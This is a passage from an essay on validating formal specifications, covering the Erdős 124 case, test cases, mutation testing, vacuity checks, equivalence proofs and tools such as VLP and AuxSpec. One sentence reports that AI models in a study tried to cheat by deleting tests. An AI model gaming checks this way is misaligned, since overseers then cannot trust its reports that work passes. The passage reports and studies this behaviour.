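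People who have written ordinary network code tend to know that messages can arrive in pieces or arrive twice. Critics expect specification writers to lose this sort of knowledge, but these developers were experts and still missed it. The proofs were valuable anyway, since mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues also built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, which is some support for the repair. However, they designed the tools after finding the bugs, so the tools may do less well on others.

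Experts make mistakes on small problems too. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che et al., 2026) cites an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in one collection of simple programs to be wrong. The paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

### An Erdős problem that was too easy

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem comes from Thomas Bloom's online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew these problems should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

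Bloom replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if a list of whole numbers starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries. The list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is an example.

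The Lean statement was apparently accurate. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, believed that it expressed a slightly stronger form of the problem on the website. Bloom thinks Erdős may have miswritten the problem, but calls this speculation. If Erdős meant the harder version, the mistake was in his own wording, so comparing the Lean statement with that wording wouldn't have revealed it.

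Bloom knew there were two versions because he knew the sources. The surprisingly short proof was another clue. James Hanson, another participant, thought it reasonable to guess that somebody had written the problem down wrong, though he added that nobody can rule out a short proof of a hard theorem. A member of Bloom's forum explained the argument in ordinary language, and Bloom judged the problem about as hard as those in mathematical competitions. If the proof had been incomprehensible, mathematicians could still have compared the sources, but they would have found it harder to tell how easy the solved version was.

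The case also gives the repair some support. The easier version had been in print since 1997, and apparently nobody had noticed how easy it was until an AI system solved it within hours. Joseph Myers, also in the discussion, suggested running an AI system on every problem in formal-conjectures, a shared collection of Lean statements, and reporting any misstated problems it found.

### Trying known answers

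The simplest test of a specification is to give it outputs that people already know to be right or wrong. Suppose patients A and B are equally urgent, A arrived first, and C is less urgent. The hospital's programmer can check whether the two sorting clauses accept the order A, B, C and reject B, A, C. They accept both, so she learns that they don't determine the order of equally urgent patients. But she will only try B, A, C if she has already thought of ties.

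*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses a program verifier to check specifications against example inputs and their expected outputs. In one example, a program must return the position of a number in the list 1, 4, 4, 6, or −1 if the number is absent. The test searches for 3 and expects −1, and it passes only if the verifier can prove that answer from the specification alone. A specification that requires only that any returned position inside the list hold the right number would fail, because 99 is outside the list and would also be allowed.

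In a study by Faria and colleagues, two AI models working together wrote specifications and proofs that passed the verifier and the tests for 98.2% of 110 programs. That figure includes any wrong specifications that the tests missed. The researchers also had to stop the models from cheating in ways such as deleting the tests.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used test cases on a larger scale in *AuxSpec*, where AI models translated 3,037 programming problems into Lean. One problem is to count the ways to pick items from a list, in order, so that they form one or more 0s, then one or more 1s, then one or more 2s. For the list 0, 1, 2, 2 there are three ways, so the specification must accept 3 as the answer and reject 2. Verus-SpecGym (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI agents that write specifications for Verus, also relies on test cases. According to Wang, Yuan and colleagues,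 it uses the verifier to settle each case and runs the specification when the verifier can't decide.

*AuxSpec* took its right answers from programs that already solved the problems, which people who specify something new don't have. A triage nurse can supply right answers by putting ten patients in order by hand, without knowing how to program. Engineers specifying a bridge joint in an unfamiliar shape have no such answers, but they can at least check whether the specification would have rejected joints that failed in the past.

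### Changing a program on purpose

With *mutation testing*, the writer doesn't have to think of the wrong answers. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than", and checks whether the specification still accepts the program. In the textbook's sorting function, this change reverses tied patients, and the two clauses accept both versions. The tool can then show the programmer the same two patients in both orders, and she can choose the one she wants without having thought of ties before or reading either program.

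Some changes that a specification accepts are harmless, so she still has to judge each one. The tool also needs a working program, which a team may not have when it writes the specification.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested AI-written specifications against real human mistakes. They collected 903 wrong solutions to programming-contest problems. For each one, they gave three AI models the problem and the wrong solution, without saying that it was wrong, and asked for a specification. A specification faithful to the problem should reject the wrong solution.

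| Model | Faithful | Accepted the faulty program by describing what it did | Accepted it because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 of 903 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 of 903 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 of 903 | 36 | 33 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification. Most of the other specifications had syntax errors, rejected the program without matching the requirement, or could not be classified. The models wrongly accepted a faulty program in 185 of 2,709 attempts, and in 111 of those the specification reproduced the program's mistake.

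One of the correct programs shows how this can happen. It counts the cells in a diamond that grows at each step by adding all the neighbouring cells, using the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it. When it was also given the problem, it described the growth step by step, which was arguably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A wrong formula copied from the code would have passed just as easily, so a system that rewards successful verification may favour copied mistakes.

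These results may understate what AI models can do, because Wang, Chen and colleagues turned off the models' thinking modes. They also sorted most of the specifications with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with human judgement.

### Specifications that every program or no program can meet

A specification is *vacuous* if programs satisfy it for a trivial reason. Suppose the hospital's programmer avoids ties by requiring all patients in the list to have different urgency levels. Elsewhere she requires at least six patients, but the hospital uses only five levels. No list meets both conditions, so the contract never applies and every function passes, including one that deletes all the patients.

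A solver can often expose this by searching for one input that meets the conditions. It can then search for an output that the specification accepts for that input, because a specification that rejects everything is also useless. *AuxSpec* includes an example of this opposite mistake. A clause had the form

for every i, i < n → A ↔ B,

where A and B are statements about position i. It looks as though A and B must agree at every position before n. Lean instead grouped it as

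for every i, (i < n → A) ↔ B.

If i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true there too. The specification therefore rejected every output. A reviewer experienced in Lean had read the clause and missed the mistake. Searching for one acceptable output could have revealed it.

Vacuity checks are attractive because people can run them without knowing anything about hospitals or bridges. But the checks only catch specifications that accept or reject everything. The two sorting clauses would pass, even though they leave the order of tied items unspecified.

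### Comparing two specifications

Two people can also write specifications separately and ask a prover to compare them. If P(x, y) means that one specification accepts output y for input x, and Q(x, y) means the same for the other, they are equivalent if

for every valid x and every y, P(x, y) ⇔ Q(x, y).

If the two specifications are not equivalent, there is some input and output that one accepts and the other rejects. Suppose the programmer's colleague includes a clause about ties and she doesn't. The prover can return the list B, A, C, which only her specification accepts, and they can ask a nurse which specification is right.

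Zeng and colleagues instead compare a specification with a program. In their example, a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the program returns 5, but the specification also allows 3. The verifier detects that the specification allows more than one answer. Sometimes the writer intends this, as when a search for 4 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 may return the position of either 4.

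*AuxSpec* provides the best figures on how much such comparisons catch. Each problem had a specification in readable logical form and a version a computer could run. Attempts to prove the two equivalent exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the test cases and the AI judges. One researcher then compared 300 of the problems with their original descriptions, without AI help. Of these, 22 (7.3%) contained errors, including one that a later proof exposed. Ten of the 23 faulty components were programs rather than specifications.

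The 300 problems had 14 known specification errors. Human review alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three. For the nine that only human review found, Wang, Yuan and colleagues had already proved the two versions equivalent, so both contained the same mistake.

The models wrote the runnable version from the readable one, so independent specifications might reveal more, but even independent writers may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The human review had only one reviewer, who knew Lean and could see a program that solved each problem. The review is good evidence that skilled people catch errors that formal comparison misses, but it doesn't show that less skilled people would.

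### Letting users read the result

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLP, a system meant to let people who can't program check AI-written code. VLP turns Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules so that the description stays faithful to the code. It highlights lines that may not match the user's request and prompts her to accept a correction, keep the line or explain what she meant. Once she approves the description, VLP derives properties from it and checks the code against them.

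Before building VLP, Yuan and colleagues studied 394 bugs in code written by two AI models. Experienced programmers judged that 325 of them (82%) were visible in the English description, usually from one line and its neighbours. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something out. For example, a model might remove records that the user expected to keep. Most of the bugs that weren't visible in the description involved details such as misuse of a library.

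VLP raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setting. In a user study, it also gave a better trade-off between checking time and code correctness. This is encouraging for people who know what they want from their data but can't program. For example, somebody who knows the emergency department can answer when VLP asks whether to drop patients with no recorded urgency level.

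But users of VLP are studying the solution, in translation. If an AI system returns forty thousand lines with no recognisable structure, an English version will be about as long and no easier to follow. Translating only the specification would avoid this problem, and Zeng and colleagues propose asking users to confirm such a translation. In their experiments an AI model took the user's place, so they didn't test whether people can do this. A faithful translation of the two sorting clauses wouldn't mention ties, either. The programmer would read that the list is in order and has the same patients, and would probably agree.

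### AI help with writing specifications

An AI system could draft the specification or suggest what it lacks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a model that, within four attempts, produced a specification that passed the tests and the AI judges for 84.3% of test problems, up from 14.3% before training. Experts reviewed 100 passing specifications from this model and a smaller one, and confirmed 90. The other ten all left out a condition on the input. This error is fairly mild because a program that satisfies such a specification still handles every valid input correctly, but the omission may make a correct program impossible to verify.

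These were programming exercises with clear descriptions. In ordinary work the greater danger is that the AI systems writing the specification and the program misread a requirement in the same way. Suppose each misreads 5% of requirements. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same requirement in only 0.25% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both misread 5%, and the checker will accept the resulting programs.

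Wang, Chen and colleagues found that keeping the specification separate from the program barely helped on faulty programs. They had the models work out what the program should do from the problem alone before looking at the code. This raised the number of faithful specifications from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of feedback raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse.

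It may be safer for the AI to find awkward outputs and let the person decide what to require. This also gives her practice and resembles the hints about missing requirements in Ma and colleagues' training for novices. She must still be able to judge the outputs, and the AI must look for kinds of mistakes other than those it makes itself.

### Reviewed specification libraries

A small group of experts could write common requirements once and maintain them for everyone. These experts would already have thought of ties, and the hospital's programmer would then choose "stable sort", a standard term for sorting that keeps tied items in their original order. She would need to understand how this differs from "sort", but a short example could explain it.

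Mathematicians already work roughly this way. Lean users share a large library called mathlib, and Epoch AI publishes Lean statements of Erdős problems that Bloom selected for a benchmark. These examples show that expert groups can maintain such collections, but not how often the entries are wrong. The errors in the collection that Zeng and colleagues reviewed suggest that expert authorship isn't enough to prevent mistakes. As with a compiler, wide use spreads a mistake but also makes someone more likely to notice it.

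A library may also lack the definitions a specification needs. Buzzard gives the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. When he wrote in November 2025, mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity, so nobody could state the conjecture with the library alone. A library will be most useful for recurring requirements and least useful for new kinds of output.

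### Practice on solutions people can study

Specification writers could also spend part of their time on solutions they can understand, even if most of their work involves ones they can't. They would need readable solutions, protected time and feedback from somebody who knows what is missing. The review in *AuxSpec* suggests a good format. Each error the reviewer recorded came with a test that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file. A trainee could receive the faulty specification, look for the error and compare her answer with the record.

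Students already study specification failures in MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*, which cover the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found and warn that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. But there is little evidence that such practice keeps specification writers competent for years, because experiments such as Ma and colleagues' were short.

Like Bainbridge's simulators, this kind of practice can't include unknown faults. Some AI solutions could help here, if someone can explain them. After reading the explanation of Aristotle's proof, mathematicians could see how much easier the problem was without the missing hypothesis, a useful lesson for anyone who states problems.

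The library's maintainers probably need this practice most, since their mistakes reach the most people, and a small group is cheaper to train than every specification writer. Other writers would still have to state whatever the library lacks. The programmer could take "stable sort" from the library, but she would have to learn from the hospital whether a patient who gets worse should join the more urgent group by arrival time or by the time the condition worsened.
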